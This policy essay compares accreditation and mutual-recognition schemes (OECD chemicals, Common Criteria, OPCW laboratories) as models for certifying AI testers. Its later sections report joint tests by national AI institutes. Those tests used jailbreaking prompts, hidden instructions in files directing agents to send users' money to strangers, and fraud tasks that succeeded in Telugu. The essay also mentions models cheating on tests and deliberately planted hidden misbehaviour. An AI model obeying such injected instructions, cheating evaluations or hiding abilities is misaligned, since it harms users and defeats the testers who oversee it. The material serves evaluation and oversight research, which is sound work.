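Despite the size of the accreditation system, it is hard to tell whether accreditation improves laboratories. Comparing the proficiency scores of accredited and unaccredited laboratories is not enough, because good laboratories are probably more likely to apply. Laboratories also know when a sample is a test and may take extra care with it. A convincing study would need disguised samples and some way to separate the effect of accreditation from the quality of the applicants. ISO/IEC describes a proficiency test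 only as possible evidence of competence and a possible sign of an emerging problem. It seems reasonable to treat accreditation as a filter that removes some bad laboratories, without assuming that it improves the rest.

Systems related to laboratory accreditation have had well-documented failures. In August 2012 an accredited certifier gave the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi a certificate for good working conditions. A few weeks later a fire there killed more than 250 people, many of whom could not get out. The accreditor had approved the auditor and the factory had passed its audit, but the building was still dangerously unsafe. The paperwork can be in order at every level of such a system even when nobody has looked closely enough at what is being certified.

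Payment is another weakness, since a client that chooses and pays its own assessor can switch to a different one. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants hired their own pollution auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, rechecked some of their readings and later rewarded accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the plants polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so the effect of payment alone is unknown. But it suggests that a rule against bias, such as the one in ISO/IEC 17025, is weak protection if the client still picks the tester.

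### Singapore's programme for AI testers

On 18 May 2026 Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), runs it. Businesses wanted outside firms to test their AI products, but there was no clear definition of a qualified testing firm, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026).

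The foundation had already spent more than a year pairing companies that use AI with specialist testers. By May this work had covered 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact*. In one project, the firm Guardrails AI tested a chatbot that helps junior doctors at Changi General Hospital look up treatment guidelines. In another, Vulcan tested a Thai banking group's internal chatbot in Thai, English and mixtures of the two.

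AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out the rules for accrediting firms that test generative AI applications. A firm must offer this testing as a service, so selling a testing product is not enough. The firm lists the tests it says it can do, and the foundation checks those claims against published guidelines. The foundation also looks at the firm's track record, finances and capacity, and at whether its declared business matches what it can do. The foundation charges no fees, and accreditation lasts 12 months.

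Under the main guideline, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, testers identify the risks relevant to an application built on a large language model, set thresholds and then test for each risk. To check for invented or inaccurate answers, they ask questions inside and outside the application's subject and separately test the part that retrieves documents. To check for biased decisions, they can change one detail of a case, such as a job applicant's sex, and see whether the decision changes.

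The foundation accredited its first five firms on 14 October 2026: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, stressed that the foundation recognises each firm only for specific kinds of test. This is the same idea as scope in laboratory accreditation. On the same day IMDA released a second kit, for AI agents. Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (2026) reports that testers use it to check whether an agent got the right result, which tools and data it used, and whether it respected its permissions.

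Singapore's programme still lacks much of what would lead other countries to accept a laboratory's accreditation. Its criteria don't refer to ISO/IEC 17025 or to recognition by other countries, and they include no proficiency test. They do include a commitment to do business in Singapore, which suits a policy to build a local industry but would be odd in a global system. The Singapore Accreditation Council, the country's established accreditor, belongs to the global arrangement, but it is separate from the programme. Another country could decide to trust Singapore's list, but no agreement calls for this.

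The foundation has dealt with one of the two payment problems by not charging testers for accreditation, so it has no fees to lose if it rejects them. But the company that built the application can still choose and pay the tester, as the plants in Gujarat did. The foundation may also introduce accredited firms to customers, and it wants the industry to grow, which could make it reluctant to remove a firm from a list of five.

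The programme covers applications such as hospital chatbots, not the dangerous capabilities of frontier models. It may therefore be most useful as a model for testing local systems, which countries would have to do at home anyway. It is much weaker evidence about whether anyone could accredit a laboratory to test a model's skill at cyberattacks. The first five firms have held their accreditation for less than two months, so it is too early to know whether their tests are good.

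### Certifying how an organisation manages AI

Certification of AI management systems is older than accreditation of AI testing laboratories and is spreading faster. Its standard, ISO/IEC 42001, dates from 2023 and requires an organisation to assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks and effects on people, choose controls, and audit itself. A certifier then audits the organisation, and an accreditation body checks the certifier. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds rules for these certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit should take.

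Accreditation for AI can build on a large existing industry. IAF (2025) counted 7,513 accredited certifiers of management systems of all kinds at the end of 2024. In November 2025 the British certifier BSI (2025) announced that UKAS had accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, in addition to its Dutch accreditation. BSI warned of a "wild west" of unaccredited AI auditors, but it has an obvious interest in the warning because it sells accredited audits. Singapore's Accreditation Council also accredits certifiers for the standard (SAC, *Launch of ISO IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*).

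These certificates can be recognised in other countries through the global arrangement, unlike an accreditation from the AI Verify Foundation. However, they describe an organisation's procedures, not the abilities of any model. A company could have a well-run process for assessing risk and still release a model that helps people attack networks, particularly if its own tests underestimated the model's abilities. A government would learn very little from the certificate about what a frontier model can do, which is perhaps why this kind of certification has been easier to standardise.

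Certifiers are now moving closer to assessing AI products themselves. In October 2026, BSI launched assurance schemes for language model performance, high-risk biometrics and product risk management, according to *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026).

### A proposal for Britain

The AI Security Institute has the expertise to define a good test of a frontier model, and UKAS knows how to assess laboratories. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) propose combining these skills. The institute would help to set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure and other sensitive uses. UKAS would then accredit the firms that met them, which would give government buyers a list of suppliers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that this would take the institute beyond its role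 as a research body and would need a political decision.

This is an opinion article and not government policy, but the division of labour is sensible. It would spare the institute from running an accreditation business and UKAS from inventing tests for a field it does not know. UKAS also belongs to the global arrangement, so its accreditations could in principle count abroad.

That possibility is in some tension with the proposal's purpose, which is "sovereign assurance" by domestic firms. If Britain trusted only British firms with its power grid, it could hardly expect France to trust those firms with the French grid. Recognition abroad would also require a standard that other countries had accepted, and requirements written by a British security body might not qualify. To fill this gap, Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking generative AI and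 for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The aim is reproducible and comparable results, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. With a standard like that, UKAS and its foreign counterparts could assess firms against the same methods.

### When models change faster than certificates

*AI Standards for Global Impact*, a report from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, says that annual certificates soon become outdated because models now update weekly. Supporters of accreditation can reply that it applies to the tester, not the model. A medical laboratory does not need a new accreditation for each patient, and a firm accredited in January could similarly test a model released in June. Its report would name the version and the date.

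A laboratory's accreditation can remain valid after a model is replaced, but its test reports still go out of date as quickly as before. AI Verify Foundation warns buyers that an assessment does not cover later changes to a system. If a hospital's chatbot gets a new underlying model, the hospital needs another test, and somebody has to pay for it. Accreditation only saves the hospital from having to check the laboratory again.

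What a certificate covers affects how long it stays current and how much information it contains about a particular model. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, can require some online services to use accredited technology for detecting terrorist content or child sexual abuse. The accreditation applies to the technology itself, which Ofcom says must meet minimum standards of accuracy. A software update could make that accreditation out of date immediately. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate stays current much longer because it covers a company's procedures, which change less often than its models, but it contains much less information about any one model. Accrediting testers is a compromise between accrediting a technology and certifying a company's procedures.

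The comparison with a medical laboratory has a more serious flaw, because a competent tester of AI can become unreliable without changing anything it does. Blood chemistry is the same every year, but AI models change quickly, and the UK institute found that some now cheat on tests. A firm whose grading software cannot detect cheating might have tested older models well but produce misleading results on newer ones.

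Singapore's 12-month limit helps, but a year is a long time given the pace of AI development. A flexible scope would let firms update their methods without seeking approval for each change. The accreditor would then need assessors who could judge whether a firm can validate new methods itself. Testing expertise is already scarce in Singapore, and most of the few people who could assess frontier testers work for AI companies, AI institutes or the testing firms themselves.

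International standards also take effect slowly. ISO and IEC published the current rules for organisers of proficiency tests in May 2023, and accreditors had until 31 May 2026 to complete the transition to them, according to ILAC's *Publication of ISO/IEC 17043:2023*. A standard for testing frontier models would have to be general to remain useful for that long, so it could require testers to justify their elicitation methods but not specify which methods to use.

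Some groups are trying continuous audits instead, but ITU notes that the data rarely leave the organisation that produced them, so another country could not rely on them. Frequent proficiency tests look more promising. Every tester could download the same open-weight model on the same day, run a set of tasks, and submit its transcripts and score. Accreditors could run these tests several times a year and keep their slower visits for things that change less, such as security, staffing and conflicts of interest. The organiser would need new tasks for every round, because testers could tune their methods to the old ones. It would also need to be at least as good at elicitation as the testers it scores.

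## Safety and security tests that countries accept from one another

Accreditation and the CIPM arrangement for measurement certificates do not oblige a regulator to accept a foreign result. In a few fields, though, governments have agreed to rely on each other's tests even where a mistake could kill people or expose secrets. Their arrangements for chemicals, medicines, IT products, airliners and chemical weapons differ in how much each country accepts from the others.

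### Chemicals: shared data, separate decisions

Companies sell many of the same chemicals around the world. APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals* explains that differing national rules led companies to repeat tests and governments to repeat assessments, and threatened to become trade barriers. In 1981 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, therefore adopted a binding decision on Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD). According to the OECD, if a laboratory in one member country follows the OECD's Test Guidelines and its principles of Good Laboratory Practice, the other members must accept the data.

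The Test Guidelines set out the method in detail. A 90-day toxicity study in rats, for example, needs at least three dose levels and a control group, with at least ten males and ten females in each. Good Laboratory Practice governs how a laboratory plans, records and archives a study, so that an inspector can reconstruct it. It dates from the 1970s, when US inspectors found that some laboratories had invented results. Each government inspects its own laboratories under common rules dating from 1989, and inspectors from other countries evaluate the national programmes. Some non-members, including India, Brazil and South Africa, have joined on the same terms.

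A government has to accept the data but can draw its own conclusion. Two countries can read the same rat study, and one can ban the chemical while the other allows it. This freedom probably made the obligation much easier for governments to agree to. AI institutes could likewise accept each other's transcripts and scores and decide separately what to do about them. They would first need something like the Test Guidelines, which they would have to revise far more often.

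OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that its work on chemicals saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year. The figure covers the whole Environment, Health and Safety Programme, of which MAD is a major part, so MAD alone saves less. OECD says the savings had grown by 75% since its 2010 report, which used data from 2006 to 2008 and put them at about €177 million a year after deducting the cost of taking part. OECD was assessing its own programme, but even half the amount would be a good return. The estimate does not address whether studies done abroad are as accurate as those done at home.

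### Medicines: an agreement that took two decades to work

Drug regulators inspect factories to check good manufacturing practice, which includes hygiene, equipment and records. In 1998 the EU and the US signed a mutual recognition agreement with an annex under which each would rely on the other's inspections. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) and the US regulator, the FDA, both say that this annex was never fully implemented.

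A trade article, *USA and EU adopt Mutual Recognition Agreement*, cites two obstacles to mutual recognition, very different legal systems and recurring trouble over exchanging detailed inspection results. An inspection report can contain trade secrets, but a foreign regulator can't do much with a report that leaves out the details. A 2012 US law gave the FDA clear authority to recognise foreign inspections, and a 2017 confidentiality commitment let it share complete reports with the EU.

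The FDA also had to assess the authorities of 28 member states, while the EU had only one American agency to assess, as PharmTech points out. For several years, FDA staff observed European audits of national agencies, and the two sides ran a pilot programme of joint inspections. They then amended the annex, giving the FDA until November 2017 to assess eight authorities and until 15 July 2019 to assess the other twenty. The FDA recognised the last, Slovakia's, on 11 July 2019, after five years of assessments, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*.

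According to the FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*, the two sides decided in 2023 to extend the arrangement to veterinary medicines, and the FDA has now recognised all 27 national authorities for human medicines and 18 for veterinary ones. Each side can still send its own inspectors, but should do so only in exceptional cases.

In 1998 the governments promised to trust each other and left most of the checking for later. The second time, they watched each other work before the promise took effect. This order seems better, although the change in US law may have mattered just as much. Having each country check every other one multiplies the work, as it did in metrology. The Network's ten members would need 90 separate assessments of each other, but only ten if they sent joint teams and shared the reports.

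### IT security: a limit on how much trust travels

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. The manufacturer states what protection its product offers, an approved laboratory tests those claims, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Other countries in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement then recognise the certificate.

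Common Criteria India's *International Partners* describes two roles for members. "Certificate authorizing" participants issue certificates and recognise those of others, while "certificate consuming" participants only recognise them. Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists Sweden, Turkey and the US among the issuers and Austria among the consumers. Jordan and Belgium joined as consumers in December 2024, bringing the total to 33 members, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. A country can therefore benefit without building a testing scheme, and even a technically strong country may prefer this route. Britain, for example, stopped issuing certificates in 2019 and became a consumer.

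To become an issuer, a country must let experts from existing issuers follow one of its evaluations from start to finish. Consumers are not tested this way because nobody relies on their work, but they may therefore be unable to tell when an issuer has done a poor job.

Common Criteria's *Certified Products* explains that the arrangement normally covers only levels 1 and 2 of the seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs). The levels describe how deeply evaluators examined a product, not how secure it is. If Germany certifies a chip at level 5, Japan has to treat the certificate as equivalent to level 2. The limit rises to level 4 if the certificate follows a "collaborative Protection Profile", a set of requirements and test activities that an international group of specialists has written for one type of product.

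The arrangement of May 2000 had a higher ceiling, recognising certificates up to level 4 without a shared profile. Its replacement took effect on 8 September 2014, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's information security office. After fourteen years, the members had decided to trust each other less, except where they had agreed in detail on the tests. Deeper evaluations depend more on the evaluator's skill and judgement, so two competent laboratories are more likely to reach different results.

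AI tests similarly range from automated question sets to weeks of attacks by experts. Countries could reasonably start by accepting one another's automated results, and add expert tests only where they have agreed on how to run them. But the expert tests are often the ones relevant to serious risks.

The arrangement also has an exception for national security. Under the text published by Common Criteria, a government that wants to use a product to protect classified information may refuse to recognise its certificate "in respect of that application only". For example, an intelligence agency can reject a firewall that the tax office has to accept. A similar exception would be hard to avoid in an agreement on AI, and it would probably cover much of the testing for cyber and weapons risks.

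In 2024, the EU adopted its own certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, and Sweden's certifier, CSEC, has published procedures for running the two side by side.

### Airliners: what happened when trust failed

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries recognise each other's airworthiness certificates if the certificates meet international minimum standards. For a new type of airliner, the authority in the manufacturer's country examines the design in depth. Other authorities then "validate" that approval, usually by looking only at selected parts of the design. An agreement of this kind between the EU and the US took effect in 2011.

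The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and other authorities accepted the design. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. An international review that included experts from nine other aviation authorities, among them China's, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not properly understood MCAS. Boeing had changed the software during development without fully informing the FAA, and the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees.

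Aviation regulators normally follow the authority that certified an aircraft's design, which for the Boeing 737 MAX was the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019 and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) did so on 12 March, a day before the FAA. EASA then refused to rely on the FAA's judgement of the repair. It reviewed more of the flight controls than MCAS, the software involved in the aircraft's two fatal crashes, and flew the modified aircraft with its own test pilots.

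The FAA cleared the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, and Brazil did so a week later. Canada and EASA took until January 2021, and China until December 2021. The regulators largely agreed on the repair but set different conditions. For example, EASA and Canada, unlike the FAA, let pilots disconnect a false stall warning that might distract them. EASA has also looked more closely at later Boeing designs.

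EASA could do all this because it certifies Airbus aircraft and employs people who know how to examine an airliner. Most countries can ground an aircraft but cannot check its repair, so in practice they wait for one of the few authorities that can. This is a strong argument against having only one AI institute that can run serious tests. A second capable institute may look wasteful for years and then turn out to be essential, though this does not mean every country needs one.

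Other countries that relied on the FAA were also relying partly on Boeing without realizing it. The same problem can arise when AI testers depend on developers, so a government that accepts another institute's evaluation would need to know which parts the institute did itself and which came from the developer.

### Chemical weapons: laboratories that must keep passing

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces a treaty with 193 member states, some of which are enemies. When it investigates an alleged attack, it needs laboratory results that are hard to dismiss. In OPCW training material, inspectors divide a sample into eight portions: one for the inspected state, two for analysis on site, and five kept for laboratories elsewhere. If the OPCW needs outside analysis, it uses at least two independent laboratories. It does not reveal which ones, according to its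 *Designated Laboratories*.

Any laboratory in a member state can apply for designation. It must be accredited for this kind of analysis, normally under ISO/IEC 17025. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) also requires a laboratory to have entered at least three of the last five proficiency tests and to have earned three As, or two As and a B, in its last three. Designated laboratories normally have to take a test every year.

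For each test, one experienced laboratory adds chemicals to the samples and another helps to grade the reports. The participants do not know what the samples contain. To get an A, they must identify every added chemical and provide enough evidence for each. A laboratory that misses one out of seven gets a B. A laboratory that reports a chemical that could not have been there fails with an F, and a designated laboratory loses its status. The penalty is severe because a false positive could lead to an accusation that a state had used chemical weapons.

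A laboratory's score depends on its evidence as well as its answers. In the test that ended in March 2026, a Hungarian military laboratory reported all seven chemicals but scored zero because its data did not support any of them. Of the 25 regular participants, 12 earned an A, 8 a B, 3 a C and 2 a D (OPCW, 2026). In the previous test, which was much harder, only 2 of 17 regular participants earned an A, and 11 laboratories failed to report the same one of the seven chemicals (OPCW, 2025).

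Requiring three good results in a row makes the filter strict. Suppose a laboratory has a 48% chance of an A and a 32% chance of a B each time, which were the shares among regular participants in the latest test. If its results are independent, its chance of qualifying is

0.48³ + 3 × 0.48² × 0.32 = 0.33

A laboratory with a 90% chance of an A and a 10% chance of a B would qualify 97% of the time. The rule therefore separates very reliable laboratories from fairly good ones, which a single test could not do.

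In March 2026 the OPCW had 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries, about one member state in eight. Four were suspended. The published grades suggest that these were the laboratories in Japan, Poland and Romania and one of India's two. The locations are uneven:

| Region | Designated laboratories, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Europe, including Russia and Türkiye | 15 |
| Asia | 10 |
| North America | 2 |
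| Latin America | 1 (Brazil) |
| Oceania | 1 (Australia) |
| Africa | 0 |

Blood, urine and other biomedical samples are harder to analyze, and fewer laboratories have qualified to do so. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2024) lists 18 in 14 countries, none in Africa or Latin America.

Africa's record shows how hard it can be to spread this kind of capacity. Since 2008 the OPCW has run a programme for the continent that includes laboratory training among many other activities. In April 2024 a police laboratory in Algeria became the first in Africa to gain designation since 2006, according to OPCW's *The Programme to Strengthen Cooperation with Africa on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). It had received a D in 2021, followed by a B and two As. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental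 Samples* (2024) included it among the 30 laboratories listed that August. In the hard 2025 test, it correctly identified six of the seven chemicals but also reported one that the graders classed as a false positive. It received an F and was missing from the list by March 2026. The list gives no reason, but the laboratory's absence is almost certainly due to the rule on false positives.

Other African laboratories are getting closer to qualifying. In the latest test, Nigeria and South Africa each earned a B, and a Moroccan police laboratory identified all seven chemicals correctly as an ungraded trial participant. Kenya's government chemists, also trial participants, identified three. The OPCW pairs aspiring laboratories with experienced ones, exchanges staff between them, and offers an easier competency test as a first step. It has not lowered the standard to get laboratories in more regions.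 A network of AI institutes would also have to choose between lowering its standard and helping more institutes meet it.

The OPCW's list of designated laboratories also includes some from the US, China, Russia and Iran. Rivals can evidently take part in the same testing system without accepting every finding. After a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, designated laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. Russia's foreign minister then announced that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different agent, BZ. The OPCW replied that it had put a precursor of BZ in a control sample to check the laboratory's work. Its quality controls explained the finding, but Russia still rejected Britain's accusation that it was responsible for the attack.

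AI institutes could borrow the idea of a prepared sample. An organiser could train a model to hide a particular skill or to misbehave under certain conditions, then ask institutes to find the hidden skill or misbehaviour. This test would have a correct answer, unlike a proficiency test on an ordinary open-weight model, so the organiser could penalise false alarms as well as misses. An institute that did well might still miss problems that arose naturally, because those might look different.

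### Comparing the five arrangements

| Arrangement | What countries accept | How they check competence | What they keep back | How long trust took | Where capability is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD chemicals data | Study data | Government inspections of laboratories, with foreign evaluation of the inspectors | The decision about risk | Eight years from the 1981 decision to common inspection rules | Open to compliant laboratories in any participating country |
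| EU–US medicines | Factory inspections | Assessment of each authority, observed audits, joint inspections | The right to inspect in exceptional cases | 21 years from signature to recognition of all EU authorities | Every EU member state and the US |
| Common Criteria | Security certificates | Peer experts follow an evaluation | Higher assurance levels and classified uses | Members lowered the general ceiling after 14 years | Only some of the 33 members issue certificates |
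| Aviation | Design certificates, with selective checks | Technical agreements and long cooperation | The right to ground or re-examine an aircraft | Decades to build, days to lose | A few authorities can examine a large airliner in depth |
| Chemical weapons | Laboratory analyses | Accreditation and repeated proficiency tests | The political response to a finding | About three years for Algeria, from a D to designation | 29 laboratories in 24 of 193 states |

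Agreeing on test methods seems to have done the most to help countries accept one another's results. OECD members must accept data from studies that follow shared guidelines, and Common Criteria members recognise certificates up to a higher assurance level where specialists have agreed on the tests. Frontier AI testing has few methods as settled as these. Direct evidence of competence, from watching inspectors at work or sending laboratories samples with known contents, also mattered, and an agreement signed in 1998 without it achieved little.

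Every arrangement let governments refuse another country's tests or decide for themselves. Countries therefore still repeat some work, which reduces the savings, but few governments would have joined otherwise. The Boeing case shows that a right to refuse is more useful when someone has the skill to use it.

Testing expertise did not always stay concentrated in a few countries. The FDA trusts drug inspectors from every EU country, probably because EU law requires each country to maintain an inspectorate and medicines factories are common. But few countries build large airliners or need to analyse nerve agents every week, so few have experts in those fields. Frontier AI looks more like aviation, since nearly all its developers are in a handful of countries.

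The five cases were hand-picked, not sampled, and they are well known partly because they lasted. Negotiations that failed leave fewer records. The favourable conditions also tended to occur together, so it is impossible to tell how much each one contributed. The cases are better evidence of what can go wrong, because a single failure such as the MAX shows that a respected authority can miss a fatal flaw.

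### Foreign assessors under the EU AI Act

EU law already allows for mutual recognition of AI assessments. *Recital 127* of the AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, supports recognising assessments by competent bodies wherever they are established, provided that the body meets the Act's requirements and the EU has an agreement covering such recognition. Under the recital, the Commission should actively pursue these agreements. A recital explains a law and creates no obligation itself, but Article 39 gives this one legal effect. It allows a body from a country with an agreement to act as a "notified body", the EU's term for an approved assessor, if it meets the same requirements or ensures an equivalent level of compliance.

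In practice, this route covers only high-risk AI systems that need an outside assessor, such as some biometric systems and AI safety components in products like medical devices. For most of the other high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, the company assesses its own system, so there is no outside assessment for another country to recognise. The EU does not appear to have concluded an Article 39 agreement with any country yet. It could try to add AI to its older mutual recognition agreements with several trading partners but, as with the medicines annex, putting the changes into practice may take longer than signing them.

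Frontier models fall under a separate chapter of the Act, on general-purpose AI. The Commission's AI Office enforces that chapter and has its own power to demand access. Article 39 does not cover the chapter. If Japan's institute tested a frontier model, the AI Office could learn from the report, but Article 39 would not require it to accept the result.

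## Joint tests by national AI institutes

The OPCW sends samples to laboratories to find out which ones it can trust, whereas the Network of AI institutes has used joint tests to learn how to test. Its members ran three exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, and the Korean and Singaporean institutes later ran another on their own. The institutes concentrated on method and treated the models' scores as secondary. Their reports are therefore quite informative about how much a score depends on the tester, which Kenya would need to know before relying on a British result.

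### One model, three institutes

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes this pilot as a proof of concept. The institutes wanted to compare procedures, so they accepted old public benchmarks (fixed sets of questions) on which strong models already scored highly. These included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a set of questions about short passages. Some SQuAD2.0 questions cannot be answered from the passage, which tests whether the model invents an answer.

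On GSM8K, the institutes' results at first differed by more than five percentage points. All three had shown the model eight worked examples, and the US and Singapore had used the same eight. The institutes shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how much it let the model write. After the correction, Singapore's score rose by more than six points.

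The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD2.0. The US institute spent extra time writing detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step.

| Institute | GSM8K accuracy (%) | SQuAD2.0 score (%) | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
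| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

The ± figures appear to be standard uncertainties, given the size of the benchmarks, so the metrologists' check applies. The British and American SQuAD2.0 scores differ by 9.4 points, and the expanded uncertainty of that difference is 2√(0.4² + 0.3²) = 1.0. The difference is more than nine times what chance would explain, although neither institute made a mistake. Their stated uncertainties cover only random variation in which questions the benchmark contains, not the effect of the prompt, which was far larger. Even on GSM8K, the corrected British and American scores are 1.6 points apart with an expanded uncertainty of about 1.6, so they only just agree, if at all.

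Only the US institute ran a third benchmark, MMMLU, in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, the worked examples were all in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages. The Network concluded that it needed native speakers.

### Ten languages and one judge model

The second exercise, in February 2025, examined whether results change with the language of the test, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Singapore, Japan and the UK led it. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists five research groups outside government that helped Australia.

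*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, without saying which results belong to which model. The test had 699 prompts about privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which here meant tricking a model into ignoring its instructions. The institutes translated the prompts from English into nine other languages, producing more than 6,000 translations, though for some languages they translated only part of the set. Singapore ran both models in every language, and a third model judged whether each answer was acceptable. Annotators from the participating institutes then marked the answers in their own languages, and their verdicts determined the published scores.

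On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, but every language scored within about 10 to 15 points of English. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Korea's institute found 127 jailbreaking cases in which the model's answers differed between Korean and English. The attack worked only in Korean in 98 of them and only in English in 29. On privacy, however, English scored 8 and 14 points below the best other language for the two models.

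The judge model disagreed with the annotators most often in Japanese (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). The rate was no more than 5% in the other four languages.

Japan's institute published counts for one set of 400 prompts, which show that the judge agreed with human annotators on most answers but missed about half or more of the unacceptable ones, which the test was meant to find. The annotators found 81 of the first model's answers unacceptable, and the judge missed 40 of these. For the second model, it missed 19 of 30. It never rejected an answer that the annotators had accepted. Overall, the judge disagreed with the annotators on only 10% of the first model's answers and 5% of the second's, because most answers were harmless and easy to grade.

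Answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful advice misled the judge most often. In a French example, a model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It refused to reveal the password but added that it was not "Delta012", and the judge ruled that it had kept the secret. Canada's institute found that the judge accepted an English ballad about a gunslinger named Caleb but rejected a Farsi version in which the hero had an Afghan name.

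The annotators were not a perfect reference either. Korea's four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds on a second reading. Canada's Cantonese annotator had to discard a prompt about copying *The Waste Land* because the poem is out of copyright in Canada. The annotators could also see the judge's verdict while they worked, which may have biased their answers towards it and made the judge seem more accurate than it was.

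According to the Korean AI Safety Institute (Korea AISI), a parallel set of tests used the Cybench benchmark to measure hacking skills. The report by Vij and colleagues covers only the language tests.

### Agents in nine languages

The third exercise, in July 2025, moved from chatbots to agents, which use tools and act over several steps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on hacking. Singapore led the first strand and ran its main tests. Other institutes translated the tasks and tools and annotated the results. Kenya also wrote ten new fraud tasks, some about mobile payments.

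Two agents, Model A (large and closed) and Model B (smaller and open-weight), attempted 156 tasks in each language. In 93 tasks, the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. In 38, the request was innocent but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The remaining 25 were innocent requests that an agent could easily handle unsafely, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password. On these, an agent also failed if it could not use the tools.

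Judge C was a large closed model. Judge D was a smaller open-weight model whose developer claims support only for English. The table gives the pass rates according to human annotators and how often each judge disagreed with the annotators. The Japanese and Mandarin pass rates are weighted averages of the rates for each type of task, and the Telugu figures are approximate.

| Language | Model A passed | Model B passed | Judge C disagreed | Judge D disagreed |
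|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 24% | 16% | 25% |
| Japanese | 52% | 25% | Not given | Not given |
| French | 51% | 35% | 15% | 24% |
| Kiswahili | 51% | 20% | 38% | 42% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% | 26% | 48% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% | 22% | 27% |
| Korean | 40% | 20% | 17% | 22% |
| Mandarin | 39% | 27% | 43% | 55% |
| Telugu | 33% | 14% | 35–40% | 35–40% |

Singapore ran each combination of model and language only once. With 156 tasks, Model A's English score has a 95% interval of about 8 points either way from chance alone, so the gap between English and French could easily be luck. The gap between English and Telugu, about 25 points, is much too large to be luck.

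The agents were less safe and less competent in Telugu than in English. When asked in English to pose as a mobile company and send customers a fake link for resetting their payment PIN, both agents refused, but they did it when asked in Telugu. Model A only partly completed 36% of its fraud tasks in Telugu, compared with 14% in English. Canada's annotators noticed the same pattern in Farsi, and thought that the agents sometimes avoided harm there only because they could not use the translated tools. If so, agents could become more dangerous in these languages as they improve.

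In Hindi and Kiswahili, by contrast, the combined pass rates were 37% and 35%, close to the 40% for English, and it was the judges that performed poorly.

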